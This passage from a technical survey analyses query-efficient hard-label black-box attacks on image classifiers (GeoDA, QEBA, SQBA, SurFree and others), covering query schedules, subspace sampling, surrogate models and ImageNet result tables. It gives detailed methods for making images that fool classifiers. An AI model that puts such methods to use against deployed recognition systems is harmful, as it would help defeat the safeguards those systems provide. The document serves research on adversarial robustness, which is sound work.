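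The bound is too loose to predict an actual distortion. The proof uses γ/√Nᵢ to limit the distance between the estimated and true normals, both of length 1. Two such vectors are never more than 2 apart, so the limit adds information only when it is below 2. In the full image space, that requires more than about 37,600 queries in a single batch, which exceeds the largest total budget in the experiments. The factor λ^(T−i) is still useful because it shows how much the errors in each batch matter. An early error shrinks by a factor of λ in every later iteration, while an error in the last batch remains in full.

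### The query schedule

The best schedule minimises e for a total of N queries. Leaving out the constant factors, the attacker has to

minimise Σ λ^(−i) rᵢ / √Nᵢ subject to Σ Nᵢ ≤ N.

At the optimum, one extra query must reduce the sum by the same amount whichever batch receives it. Otherwise, moving a query from one batch to another would improve the result. The reduction from one more query in batch i is about ½ λ^(−i) rᵢ Nᵢ^(−3/2), and making this equal for all batches gives

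Nᵢ ∝ (λ^(−i) rᵢ)^(2/3).

Late in the attack, rᵢ is close to r and hardly changes, so each batch should be λ^(−2/3) times as large as the previous one.

The experiments use λ = 0.6 and a first batch of 70 queries, because a long schedule could otherwise make that batch too small. Each batch is 0.6^(−2/3), or about 1.41, times the size of the previous one, so the first six are 70, 98, 138, 194, 273 and 384. Six batches add up to 1,159 queries, ten to 5,026 and fourteen to 20,125. Rounded to the nearest whole iteration, budgets of 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 queries therefore give 6, 10 and 14 iterations, as the paper reports. For the 1,000-query budget, the formula scales the six batches down slightly, so the last has about 332 queries.

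GeoDA's last batch takes a third of the budget at 1,000 queries and nearly 30% at the two larger budgets. With a budget of 20,000, it uses about 5,800 queries, compared with roughly 650 in HSJA's 42nd and last batch. GeoDA's distortion therefore stays level for more than a quarter of the run, until the final search. An attacker who stops at 19,000 queries has only the result of the thirteenth iteration, reached at about query 14,000.

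Large batches save time, however, because the queries within a batch don't depend on one another and the attacker can submit them in parallel, as Liu and colleagues observe of qFool. GeoDA needs 14 such batches for 20,000 queries, plus its searches. The optimisation doesn't count those searches in the budget. If each took 26 queries, as in HSJA, they would add 156 queries at the smallest budget and 364 at the largest.

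Rahmati and colleagues chose λ by running the attack on ten images outside the test set, with budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 queries. A value close to 0 puts almost all the queries into the last batch, and a value of 1 makes all batches equal. The attack did worst near these two extremes. In a further comparison in *GeoDA*, across a range of budgets, growing batches did best and a single batch did worst. A single batch does badly because even an accurate estimate leaves most of the error from curvature in place.

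A λ of 0.6 is hard to reconcile with a nearly flat boundary. If λ = (κr)², then κr is about 0.77, and the radius of curvature is only 1.3 times the distance to the boundary. If κr were 0.1, λ would be 0.01 and each batch would be more than 20 times the size of the one before, which is almost the same as using the single batch that did so badly. The theory explains why batches should grow, but the rate of growth comes from those ten images.

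### Results on ImageNet

The main test uses a pre-trained ResNet-50 and 350 random validation images that it classifies correctly. The table gives the median ℓ2 distortion reported in *GeoDA*. In the subspace version, the attacker draws the perturbations only from low-frequency patterns, which makes the normal easier to estimate.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
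| qFool | 16.05 | 7.52 | 1.12 |
| GeoDA, full space | 11.76 | 3.35 | 1.06 |
| GeoDA, subspace | 8.16 | 2.51 | 1.01 |

The full-space medians correspond to average changes of about 7.7, 2.2 and 0.7 grey levels per value. The subspace lowers the median by 31% at 1,000 queries, 25% at 5,000 and 5% at 20,000, so it helps most when queries are scarce. Using a direction from a surrogate ResNet-34 also reduced the distortion. GeoDA's medians are lower than HSJA's in the same table, but the table's HSJA medians are higher than those Chen and colleagues measured.

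qFool is the most informative comparison for the query schedule, since it shares GeoDA's estimator and its restart from x. It used three iterations at every budget. GeoDA's full-space median was 27% lower at 1,000 queries and 55% lower at 5,000, but just 5% lower at 20,000. The two attacks differ in other details as well, so the schedule may not account for the whole gain.

The query counts are uncertain because the supplement by Rahmati and colleagues lists the same three full-space medians for ResNet-50, but at 500, 2,000 and 10,000 queries. The schedule would give about 4, 7 and 12 iterations at those budgets, whereas the main table lists 6, 10 and 14. This mismatch suggests, but does not prove, that the medians belong to the budgets in the main table. The supplement also gives medians for ResNet-101 of 17.91, 6.38 and 1.87, which are between 50% and 90% higher than those for ResNet-50.

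The two values in GeoDA's main table for attacks with full access to the network are probably on a different scale from the rest of the table, which makes them unreliable for judging how far GeoDA is from the minimum distortion. The table gives a median ℓ2 distortion of 0.026 for DeepFool and 0.034 for Carlini & Wagner, which would put GeoDA at 20,000 queries about 40 times above DeepFool. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) reports much higher medians, 0.31 for DeepFool and 0.21 for Carlini & Wagner, on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with pixels between 0 and 1. The best of the seven attacks in that paper reached 0.09, and the DeepFool error that Brendel and colleagues measured converts to about 0.11.

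The 0.09 is a better reference, because the attack that reached it uses much the same geometry as GeoDA. That attack finds a misclassified point, treats the boundary there as a hyperplane and moves to the point on the hyperplane nearest to x, but it uses the true gradient. It converged in no more than about six rounds. GeoDA's median after 14 iterations and 20,000 queries is about 12 times as large as 0.09. Since curvature did not prevent the other attack from reaching 0.09, most of the gap must come from noise in GeoDA's estimated normals.

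The flat model becomes more accurate as the attack proceeds. If the shortest distance is 0.1 and the boundary is flat, estimates from the last batch alone would give distortions of about 2.7, 1.3 and 0.6 at the three budgets. The measured full-space medians are 4.4, 2.7 and 1.7 times as large, as expected if the boundary looks flatter over shorter distances. However, the calculation ignores any reuse of earlier batches.

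### Other norms

The attacker can also use the hyperplane to minimise other measures of distortion. For the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any pixel value, the attacker keeps only the signs of the entries in ŵ, as in HSJA's ℓ∞ version, and searches from x in that direction. In *GeoDA*, the median ℓ∞ distortion in the full space was 0.053 after 1,000 queries and 0.009 after 20,000, or about 14 and 2 grey levels. In the subspace, it was 0.022 and 0.003 after the same numbers of queries.

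A sparse version changes as few pixel values as possible. It takes the largest entries of ŵ and pushes the corresponding values to the end of their permitted range, changing more values until the image crosses the estimated hyperplane. The real boundary may lie farther away, leaving the image with its correct label, so the attack aims somewhat beyond the hyperplane. With 500 queries, it fooled the network on 88.44% of images while changing a median of 4.29% of the values. With 10,000 queries, it fooled the network on 91.17% of images with a median of 2.36%. SparseFool, which has full access to the network, succeeded on every image with a median of 0.23%.

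## QEBA: sampling in a smaller space

Most of the error in HSJA's and GeoDA's gradient estimates comes from sampling perturbations in a space of 150,528 dimensions. *QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) keeps HSJA's loop but samples from a subspace with far fewer dimensions, chosen so that it probably contains a large part of the gradient. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of attacks on models with hidden internals, also describes QEBA as a change to HSJA's gradient estimate.

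QEBA uses the same step size and perturbation size as HSJA, with 100 queries per gradient estimate. Li and colleagues concentrate on targeted attacks.

### Three subspaces

Let W be a matrix whose n columns are orthonormal vectors in image space. QEBA draws a random n-dimensional vector v, converts it into an image-sized perturbation u = Wv, and submits b + δu to the classifier, where b is the boundary point. It then multiplies each perturbation by +1 or −1 according to the returned label and averages the results, as in HSJA's basic estimate. If n equals the full image dimension D, QEBA reduces to HSJA.

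Li and colleagues tried three subspaces, each with n = 9,408, a sixteenth of the full number of dimensions.

- **QEBA-S (spatial)** draws random noise at 56 × 56 pixels in three colours and enlarges it to 224 × 224 by interpolation. This exploits the tendency of neighbouring pixels to have similar gradient values.
- **QEBA-F (frequency)** combines cosine waves that run across the whole image. It uses the 56 lowest frequencies in each direction, in each colour channel. These are patterns from the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which image compression also uses. Li and colleagues expect low frequencies to hold most of the gradient information and high frequencies to be mostly noise.
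- **QEBA-I (intrinsic)** obtains its directions from surrogate models. The attacker computes gradients for many images, averages them over five networks, and extracts the 9,408 directions that account for most of their variation (a principal component analysis).

Only QEBA-I needs surrogate models, and preparing its subspace takes no queries to the target model. Li and colleagues used gradients from 280,000 images, which they describe as part of ImageNet's validation set. The standard validation set has 50,000 images, so either the count or the description must be wrong.

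### How much more accurate the estimate becomes

Let ρ be the length of the gradient's projection onto the subspace, divided by the gradient's full length. Li and colleagues prove that, for very small perturbations, the expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is

c·ρ·√(B/n),

where B is the number of perturbations and c is a constant between 2/π and 1. For large n, the proof gives c ≈ 0.80.

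The formula follows from a short calculation. A random unit vector in n dimensions has an average absolute component of about 0.8/√n along any given direction. After HSJA's sign reversals, the average of B vectors therefore has a component of 0.8/√n along the projected gradient. This average has length 1/√B because the vectors are nearly perpendicular. Dividing the component by the length gives 0.8√(B/n). The factor ρ accounts for the part of the gradient outside the subspace, which can't be estimated from perturbations inside it.

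In the full space, ρ = 1 and n = 150,528, so 100 queries give a cosine of 0.021. Li and colleagues report that a subspace with a sixteenth of the dimensions can reach ρ = 0.5, and the formula then gives

0.80 × 0.5 × √(100/9,408) = 0.041.

Their paper gives the cosine as "around 0.06", as does the conference version of *QEBA* (2020). But even the largest c the theorem allows gives only 0.052. A cosine of 0.06 would require about 210 queries, or a ρ of 0.73. The estimate is therefore about twice as accurate as in the full space, not three times.

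Because accuracy grows with the square root of the number of queries, 25 perturbations from the subspace give the same accuracy as 100 from the full space. The proportional saving over a whole iteration is smaller because the binary search still takes 26 queries. Cutting the first batch from 100 to 25 would reduce HSJA's first iteration from 127 queries to 52.

A subspace helps only if it contains more of the gradient than a random one would. A random subspace has ρ ≈ √(n/D), or 0.25 for 9,408 dimensions, and the formula then gives the same cosine as sampling in the full space. In general, using a subspace multiplies the cosine by ρ√(D/n), which is 2 for a subspace of this size with ρ = 0.5.

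The tolerance for binary search can also be twice as large. A perturbation in the subspace typically moves the image twice as far along the normal as one of equal length in the full space, so the boundary point can lie twice as far from the boundary before the labels become too one-sided. QEBA doesn't use this extra tolerance because it still sets δ to the distortion divided by the full 150,528 dimensions.

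### Choosing the number of dimensions

Shrinking the subspace reduces the noise but also leaves out more of the gradient. For a fixed batch, the cosine is proportional to ρ/√n, so halving n helps as long as ρ falls by less than 29%. *Progressive-Scale Boundary Blackbox Attack via Projective Gradient Estimation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) proves that this trade-off has an optimum.

PSBA, an attack by Zhang and colleagues, finds the best pattern size by trial. It starts with coarse patterns and tries finer ones, for example 7 × 7, then 14 × 14, then 28 × 28. At each size it uses 1,000 queries per image on a validation set, and it stops when the average distortion no longer improves. A generative network, trained on gradients from any available model, turns small random vectors into image-sized perturbations. They report that PSBA did significantly better than HSJA and QEBA on ImageNet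 and three other datasets, and that the best size varied relatively little between models and datasets.

Zhang and colleagues also identify a third factor, sensitivity, which is how strongly the conversion from the small space to the image stretches the gradient's direction compared with other directions. This matters for QEBA-S because the patterns of neighbouring enlarged pixels overlap. They are therefore not perpendicular, although Li and colleagues' theorem assumes they are, and interpolation amplifies smooth patterns more than fine ones. The conversion can also be nonlinear. *Nonlinear Projection Based Gradient Estimation for Query Efficient Blackbox Attacks* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions under which a nonlinear projection beats a linear one, and conditions under which the linear one is better.

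### The limit on distortion

Restricting the perturbations can also put a floor under the distortion. Suppose the boundary is flat, at distance r from x, with unit normal w. A perturbation v crosses the boundary only if w·v ≥ r. If v lies in the subspace, w·v can't exceed ρ‖v‖, so

‖v‖ ≥ r/ρ.

With ρ = 0.5, even a perfect attack inside the subspace ends at twice the minimum distortion, no matter how many queries it uses. Zhang and colleagues show that when the margin and the projection are both linear, ρ is the highest cosine any estimate from the subspace can reach.

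GeoDA's subspace version is subject to this limit in full. Because it searches from x along an average of low-frequency patterns, every altered image it produces differs from x only by such patterns. For the flat boundary, a final batch of N queries gives a distortion of about

(r/ρ)·√(1 + πn/2N).

The first factor is the limit imposed by the subspace, and the second is the noise in the estimate. A subspace of 9,408 dimensions with ρ = 0.5 halves the distortion when N is small. Sampling in the full space does equally well only when a single batch reaches about 59,000 queries.

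In its test of prior information, *GeoDA* reports that low-frequency patterns reduced the distortion by approximately 27%. In its main table, the gain shrank from 31% at the smallest budget to 5% at the largest, and the flat-boundary formula reproduces much of this decline. Using the 5,625 coefficients that Maho and colleagues give as the size of GeoDA's default subspace, and a ρ of about 0.28 to match the gain at 1,000 queries, the formula gives gains of about 26% at 5,000 queries and 13% at 20,000. This rough fit ignores curvature and any reuse of earlier batches, but it suggests that GeoDA's subspace holds much less of the gradient than the 0.5 that Li and colleagues report for theirs.

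### What remains of the starting image

QEBA can go slightly outside its subspace, because it keeps a trace of the starting image. If p is the current perturbation, b − x, the attack adds a step ξĝ along the estimated gradient and then moves a fraction α of the way back to x. The new perturbation is

(1 − α)(p + ξĝ).

The step lies in the subspace, but p still contains a copy of the difference between the starting image and x, scaled down further with every iteration. If each step is nearly perpendicular to p, as a noisy estimate usually is, and the first step size tried, ‖p‖/√t, always works, the copy makes up 1/√(T + 1) of the perturbation's length after T iterations. That is a third after eight iterations (roughly 1,000 queries) and a tenth after 99.

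The remnant fades as the attack approaches r/ρ, so it is of little use for getting below that limit. It can also be visible. HSJA keeps the same kind of remnant, and when Li and colleagues used it to attack a commercial face detector, it left the shape of a cat's ears behind a woman's head.

Maho and colleagues observed that QEBA's results often keep the label of the starting image and sometimes settle far from the nearest boundary. In one untargeted attack on a picture of a chickadee, QEBA started from an image labeled stingray, and after 1,000 queries its result still had that label, at a distortion of 20.8. GeoDA started with the same stingray image but ran a new search from the original picture, and reached a distortion of 5.8 with the label brambling. On a picture of a king penguin, however, both attacks reached a distortion of 2.6.

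Returning to x is a disadvantage at larger budgets. In Maho and colleagues' untargeted test on ImageNet, the mean distortion after 10,000 queries was 2.09 for QEBA, 3.48 for HSJA with small batches and 4.63 for GeoDA. This order is consistent with the limit on GeoDA's subspace, but GeoDA also loses accuracy by relying heavily on its latest estimate, and the test doesn't separate the two effects.

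### Targeted results on ImageNet

Li and colleagues tested QEBA on a pre-trained ResNet-18 with 50 random pairs of correctly classified ImageNet images. In each pair, one image supplied the target class and the other was the image to alter. The table gives success rates.

| Mean squared error at most | ℓ2 distortion | Queries | HSJA | QEBA-S | QEBA-F | QEBA-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 38.8 | 5,000 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
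| 0.01 | 38.8 | 10,000 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 38.8 | 20,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 12.3 | 5,000 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| 0.001 | 12.3 | 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 0.001 | 12.3 | 20,000 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 0.0001 | 3.9 | 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 0.0001 | 3.9 | 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.0001 | 3.9 | 20,000 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

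Each successful pair adds 0.02 to the success rate. At a mean squared error of 0.001 and 5,000 queries, HSJA succeeded on 8 pairs and the QEBA versions on 18 to 21. At 20,000 queries, HSJA succeeded on 42 and the QEBA versions on 48 or 49. The gap between HSJA and QEBA is too large and too consistent to be chance, but the three versions of QEBA differ by only a few pairs in most rows.

QEBA needed about half as many queries as HSJA at the strictest threshold. Its success rate was 0.20 to 0.32 with 10,000 queries, compared with 0.28 for HSJA with 20,000, and the pattern was the same for QEBA with 5,000 and HSJA with 10,000. At a threshold of 0.001, the reduction was somewhat less than half. These reductions are about what the cosine formula implies for an attack that keeps its batches at 100. Its estimates are twice as accurate, so it needs half as many updates if each one brings twice the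 improvement.

In the one ImageNet example that *QEBA* follows step by step, the gain over HSJA took a few updates to appear. HSJA and the three QEBA versions had similar distortions after about 600 queries. After about 2,400, the ℓ2 distortion was 14.5 for HSJA and 8.0 for QEBA-S, and after about 11,700 it was 4.2 for HSJA and 1.8 for QEBA-S.

The success rates show no sign that the subspace limits how short the distance can get, but such a limit would probably be too small to affect them. If we again take the shortest targeted distance to be 0.96, a ρ of 0.5 puts the limit at about 1.9, half the strictest threshold.

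QEBA-I did no better than the two simpler versions, even with access to five surrogate models. Li and colleagues suspect that 280,000 gradients are too few to find the best directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions. They also attacked a ResNet-18 that recognises 100 people in CelebA photographs. With 5,000 queries, HSJA met the 0.0001 threshold on 76% of pairs and QEBA on 90% to 96%. Li and colleagues attribute the higher rates to the smaller number of classes.

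### Which low-frequency patterns work best

QEBA-F and GeoDA use cosine waves that span the whole image. An attacker can also divide the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, as JPEG compression does, and build the perturbation from low-frequency patterns within each block. Maho and colleagues compared these options for SurFree, which tries one random direction at a time. SurFree also benefits when that direction has a larger component along the normal, and the cosine between the normal and a random direction in the subspace is typically ρ/√n.

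The table gives their mean ℓ2 distortion on ImageNet. In the "image-shaped" rows, the size of each random coefficient depends on the corresponding coefficient of the original image, so the perturbation is strongest where the image already has strong patterns.

| Directions | Share of coefficients | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100% | 27.23 | 17.20 |
| Full-image cosines | 50% | 26.50 | 15.35 |
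| Full-image cosines | 25% | 32.08 | 21.23 |
| 8 × 8 blocks | 50% | 19.49 | 10.69 |
| 8 × 8 blocks | 25% | 18.26 | 9.93 |
| 8 × 8 blocks, image-shaped (proportional) | 50% | 20.11 | 11.96 |
| 8 × 8 blocks, image-shaped (proportional) | 25% | 20.29 | 12.22 |
| 8 × 8 blocks, image-shaped (tanh) | 50% | 17.38 | 10.22 |
| 8 × 8 blocks, image-shaped (tanh) | 25% | 18.20 | 10.61 |

The type of pattern mattered more than the number of dimensions. With half the coefficients, full-image cosines gave 11% less distortion than pixels after 1,000 queries, and 8 × 8 blocks gave 38% less. Maho and colleagues attribute the blocks' advantage to a better compromise between locating a pattern in space and in frequency. SurFree's lead over the other attacks depended partly on the type of pattern. With full-image cosines, it was ahead only for about the first 800 queries.

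Keeping a quarter of the full-image coefficients made the attack worse than using pixels. Maho and colleagues attributed this to the loss of too many frequencies, but the result doesn't follow from the flat-boundary calculation. The limit r/ρ should be far below distortions of 20 to 30, and a quarter of the coefficients can slow the search only if they hold less than half of the gradient's length. Li and colleagues found about half of that length in a sixteenth of the dimensions. One possible explanation is that the boundary has a different mix of frequencies so far from the original image, but neither study measured this.

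When an image had sharp edges, making the coefficients proportional to those of the image concentrated too much of the perturbation in a few coefficients. The tanh function limits the largest values, and it gave the lowest distortion after 100 queries. Unshaped blocks with a quarter of the coefficients gave slightly lower distortion after 1,000. Maho and colleagues chose tanh with half the coefficients because they designed SurFree for small query budgets.

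### Help from surrogate models

A subspace uses general knowledge about images, while a surrogate model can suggest a direction for one particular image. GeoDA takes this direction, g, from a DeepFool attack on the surrogate and draws its perturbations with covariance

βI + (1 − β)ggᵀ.

The attack ignores the surrogate when β = 1. When β = 0, every perturbation lies along g, and the labels determine only which way to move along that line. At intermediate values, the attack favours g but still tests other directions in case the surrogate is wrong. GeoDA's test with a ResNet-34 surrogate was a favourable case because the target, a ResNet-50, has a closely related design.

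The cosine formula converts the accuracy of a surrogate's direction g into an equivalent number of queries. If g has a cosine of 0.1 with the true normal, it is as accurate as an estimate from about 2,400 random perturbations in the full space. With a cosine of 0.02, it is only as accurate as an estimate from about 100.

*Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Park, Miller and McLaughlin, 2024) introduces SQBA, an attack for query budgets too small for HSJA to make much progress. SQBA uses the surrogate's gradient to make its first misclassified image, then runs a binary search back towards x. Next, it computes the surrogate's gradient at several points along the line from x to a misclassified image. Near x, this gradient is almost parallel to the line, so following it mostly moves the image away from x. From about a fifth of the way along, it is nearly perpendicular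 to the line, which is what the attack needs to move along the boundary. SQBA tries several of these gradients on the target and keeps the one that brings the image closest to x. When the steps become small, it switches to HSJA's estimate, starting with batches of only about ten queries.

Park and colleagues tested SQBA on 1,000 correctly classified images from 100 ImageNet classes. They counted an attack as successful if the perturbation's ℓ2 length was at most 10% of the image's own. For an image with a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5, this allows an ℓ2 distortion of about 19, which is a fairly loose limit. The table gives success rates with a ResNet-18 as SQBA's surrogate.

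| Target | Attack | 100 queries | 250 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-b3 | HSJA | 1.7% | 5.2% | 24.6% |
| EfficientNet-b3 | SQBA | 33.8% | 38.2% | 55.2% |
| VGG-16 | HSJA | 2.2% | 10.2% | 40.8% |
| VGG-16 | SQBA | 65.5% | 69.2% | 80.9% |

The surrogate mainly helps SQBA early in the attack. Between 100 and 1,000 queries on EfficientNet-b3, SQBA's success rate rose by 21 percentage points and HSJA's by 23. Access to a surrogate was not enough by itself to beat HSJA, since the Biased Boundary Attack, which also uses one, reached only 21.6% on EfficientNet-b3 and 40.6% on VGG-16 after 1,000 queries.

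SQBA's advantage over HSJA nearly disappeared when the target was adversarially trained. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with 1,000 queries, SQBA succeeded on 79.2% of images with a GoogLeNet surrogate, and HSJA on 60.5%. On the adversarially trained version, the rates were 22.5% for SQBA and 22.1% for HSJA. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their attack performs worse when the surrogate's gradients disagree with the target's.

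*RobustBlack* (2024) measured this disagreement on 1,000 ImageNet images. The gradients of robust models were closer to those of other robust models than to those of ordinary ones, even across very different designs and sizes. A robust surrogate is therefore a better guide to a robust target, but it raised success rates by at most 6.42%, and the best attack on the strongest defence still succeeded only 12.5% of the time. Matching the surrogate to a defence also made the attacks less effective against ordinary models, so the attacker needs some idea of how the developer trained the target.

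Later attacks combine several surrogate directions with random ones. Ma and colleagues approximate the projection of the true gradient onto the space these directions span. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) adds surrogate directions to a faster search procedure. On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, Ma and colleagues report needing fewer queries than 11 earlier attacks, and the second paper reports needing fewer than 13.

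## SurFree: searching geometrically without a gradient estimate

Unlike HSJA, GeoDA and QEBA, SurFree uses no queries to estimate the normal vector. It draws a random direction, looks for the best misclassified image in the plane containing that direction, moves there and draws another direction. Smaller batches didn't seem to slow HSJA down, so Maho and colleagues extrapolated to no batch at all and used the queries to try more directions.

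### The best point in a plane

Let b be the current boundary point, d its distance from the original image x, and u the unit vector pointing from x to b. SurFree draws a random unit vector v perpendicular to u and considers only images of the form

z(α, θ) = x + d(1 − α)(cos θ · u + sin θ · v).

Here θ is the angle between u and the line from x to the new image, and α is the fraction by which the distortion falls, so an image with α = 0.1 is 10% closer to x than b is.

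Suppose the boundary cuts this plane in a straight line through b, and let ψ be the angle between u and the normal to that line. The point on the line nearest to x then lies at angle ψ from u and distance d cos ψ from x. With d = 20 and ψ = 20°, the distortion falls to 18.8. If ψ = 0, the line from x to b meets the boundary at a right angle, so b is already the closest boundary point to x in this plane.

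The attacker doesn't know ψ, but can still choose well. The image z(α, θ) is misclassified if it lies on the far side of the line, which means

(1 − α) cos(θ − ψ) ≥ cos ψ.

When θ and ψ are both positive, this rearranges to

(1 − (1 − α) cos θ) / ((1 − α) sin θ) ≤ tan ψ.

The attacker controls everything on the left, and the unknown angle appears only on the right. For any desired reduction α, the best θ is therefore the one that makes the left side as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives

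cos θ = 1 − α,

and the left side then equals tan θ. The whole condition shrinks to θ ≤ ψ.

With this coupling, the attacker only has to search over the angle θ. The candidate at angle θ lies at distance d cos θ from x, and together the candidates form a circle whose diameter is the segment from x to b. The lines from any point on this circle to x and to b meet at a right angle, so each candidate is the closest point to x on one straight boundary through b. The circle contains the closest point for every such boundary.

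Along the circle from b towards x, the label is wrong up to the angle ψ and correct from there on. Because there is only one crossing, a binary search on θ finds it, and it is the boundary point closest to x in the plane. HSJA's search along a straight line back to x also finds a crossing, but how close that crossing is to x depends on the length of the preceding step.

### One direction at a time

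To draw v on ImageNet, SurFree gives each coefficient in the chosen low-frequency half a random value of −1, 0 or 1, scales it according to the image's content and converts the pattern to pixels. It then removes any component along u or the last 100 directions, so that v does not repeat a recent direction.

The sign of ψ is unknown as well, so the attack has to test both sides. With a maximum angle of 30° and T = 3, it tries up to six candidates in the order 30°, −30°, 20°, −20°, 10°, −10° and stops at the first one that the classifier gets wrong. Large angles come first because they bring the largest reductions in distortion.

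Suppose d = 20 and ψ = 24°. The classifier returns the correct label at 30° and −30° and a wrong one at 20°, which reduces the distortion to 18.8. A binary search between 20° and 30° then refines the angle. It stops after ten steps, or earlier if the remaining range, measured along the circle, falls below 1% of d. Here it stops after five steps, so this direction takes eight queries in total. The final angle is 23.75°, with a distortion of 18.31, compared with a best possible value of 18.27.

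If ψ were 8°, all six tests would fail. SurFree would then give up the direction, multiply the maximum angle by 0.98 and draw another. After a success, it divides the maximum angle by 0.98. (As printed, the pseudocode also gives up when the sixth test succeeds, which is presumably a slip.)

Successes and failures change the maximum angle by the same factor, so the angle settles where about half of the directions fail. These failures lose little of the possible gain. For a random direction, the component along the boundary's normal roughly follows a bell curve, and the gain is proportional to the square of that component. The weaker half of the directions therefore accounts for only about 7% of the total gain. Even if the weakest two thirds of all directions failed, the loss would be under a fifth. When half fail, the angle tests take an average of 5.3 queries per direction, and the binary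 searches bring the total to about seven.

Like QEBA's, SurFree's perturbation keeps a trace of the starting image. Each move turns u slightly towards v, and the starting direction's share of the perturbation's length shrinks to d/d₀, where d is the current distortion and d₀ the first. When distortion has fallen from 39 to 10, this share is about a quarter.

### Interpolation and the MNIST ablation

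If the boundary bulges towards x, the point on the circle is no longer the nearest one. An optional interpolation step, taken from the 2007 watermarking attack, corrects for this. Let θ* be the angle that the binary search found. SurFree runs a second search along the ray at θ*/2 and finds the boundary there at distance δ. It then has three boundary points, at angles 0, θ*/2 and θ*, and fits a parabola to their distances. These distances are d, δ and d′ = d cos θ*, and the parabola is lowest at

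θ̂ = (θ*/4) · (3d + d′ − 4δ) / (d + d′ − 2δ).

A third search along the ray at θ̂ gives a new boundary point, and the attack keeps the closest point it has found. With d = 20 and θ* = 20° again, δ would be 19.1 on a straight boundary. If the boundary bulges so that δ is 18.6, the minimum distortion is about 18.5, at about 14°, compared with 18.8 without interpolation. This small gain requires two extra binary searches.

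Maho and colleagues tested how much each component of SurFree helps on MNIST, using a small convolutional network with 99.14% accuracy. They attacked 100 correctly classified digits with up to 1,000 queries each, drawing directions from all pixels. They compared the regular attack with SignSearch, a version that skips the binary search and accepts the first misclassified candidate, and also tested both with interpolation added.

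SignSearch kept up with the regular attack only at the beginning. Interpolation sometimes reduced distortion substantially, depending on the direction, but its extra searches slowed the attack overall. Its results also varied more when Maho and colleagues attacked one image 20 times. The regular attack was the fastest and most predictable, and they took its rapid progress as evidence that the flat model is good enough. Testing more than three angles per side didn't help, because the binary search refines the angle anyway. Factors other than 0.98 also worked, as long as the maximum angle could change.

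### What a query buys on a flat boundary

The MNIST test compares versions of SurFree only with one another, so it doesn't test whether skipping gradient estimates is a good idea. We can check this roughly with a geometric calculation, which is not in any of the papers on these attacks. It assumes a perfectly flat boundary at distance r from x, with unit normal w.

The component of u along w is r/d. When SurFree fully exploits a perpendicular direction v, the squares of the two components add up:

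(r/d_new)² = (r/d)² + (w·v)².

In D dimensions, the square of a random direction's component averages about 1/D. After k directions, the average is therefore

(r/d)² = (r/d₀)² + k/D.

An attack that starts in a random direction has d₀ ≈ r√D, and the formula becomes d ≈ d₀/√(1 + k), which explains why the attack makes large gains early and small ones late. Three directions halve the initial distortion, and fifteen cut it to a quarter. From a starting distortion of 39, SurFree needs 99 directions to reach 3.9 and another 300 to reach 1.95.

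Distortion falls more slowly on real boundaries than the formula predicts. At seven queries per direction, the formula predicts a drop of roughly 70% between the 100th and the 1,000th query, but in the ImageNet test with unrestricted pixel directions, the mean fell by 37%.

A gradient estimate can use the same circle. The attacker averages B signed perturbations and then searches the plane containing u and the estimate. The gain is now the square of the estimate's cosine with w. By the formula of Li and colleagues, this is about (2/π)·B/D for large batches in the full space. For perpendicular perturbations, the average is

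(1 + (2/π)(B − 1)) / D.

When B = 1, this is 1/D, the same as for a fully exploited SurFree direction. SurFree is therefore better described as using a batch of one, and its search also determines the sign. The table compares it with larger batches, each followed by a search of 26 queries, as in HSJA.

| Method on a flat boundary | Queries per update | Gain in (r/d)², in units of 1/D | Gain per query |
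|---|---|---|---|
| SurFree, one direction | 7 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Estimate from 10 perturbations | 36 | 6.7 | 0.19 |
| Estimate from 30 perturbations | 56 | 19.5 | 0.35 |
| Estimate from 100 perturbations | 126 | 64 | 0.51 |

A flat decision boundary alone favours gradient estimates over SurFree. One query with a small perturbation gives the sign of the gradient along a direction, and in a large batch that sign captures 2/π, or 64%, of what the direction could contribute. SurFree captures nearly all of it but needs several queries per direction. To beat a large batch, it would have to use fewer than 1.6.

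A fourfold difference in gain per query means only a twofold difference in distortion, because distortion depends on the square root of that gain. After 1,000 queries on a flat boundary, an attack that starts at a distortion of 39 would reach about 3.4 with SurFree and, as calculated earlier, 1.8 with HSJA.

An attacker estimating a gradient can submit a batch of queries at once, but SurFree's binary search needs each answer to choose the next image, so a long attack takes many more rounds. SurFree's test images are much farther apart, however. At d = 20, the candidate at 30° differs from the current image by an average of more than six grey levels per value, so rounding to whole grey levels does little harm at this stage, though it would erase HSJA's perturbations.

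### Where the early lead comes from

SurFree outperformed HSJA, GeoDA and QEBA at small budgets on ImageNet, which is the opposite of what the calculation predicts. Part of the reason is that SurFree starts reducing distortion sooner. HSJA with batches of 100 can't improve on its first boundary point until query 128. By then SurFree has tried about 18 directions, which on a flat boundary would have reduced its distortion from 39 to about 9. But HSJA's first update would bring its own distortion down to about 6 within the next 26 queries, so the earlier start explains a lead that lasts only about 150 queries. With HSJA batches of 10, it would explain an even shorter lead.

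The type of direction explains another part of SurFree's lead. With full-image cosines, like those of GeoDA and QEBA, the lead ended at about 800 queries. With 8 × 8 blocks, QEBA overtook SurFree only at around 3,750. The blocks therefore prolong a lead that SurFree already has without them. On MNIST, SurFree led for about 5,000 queries with plain pixel directions, so the choice of patterns can't explain its lead there.

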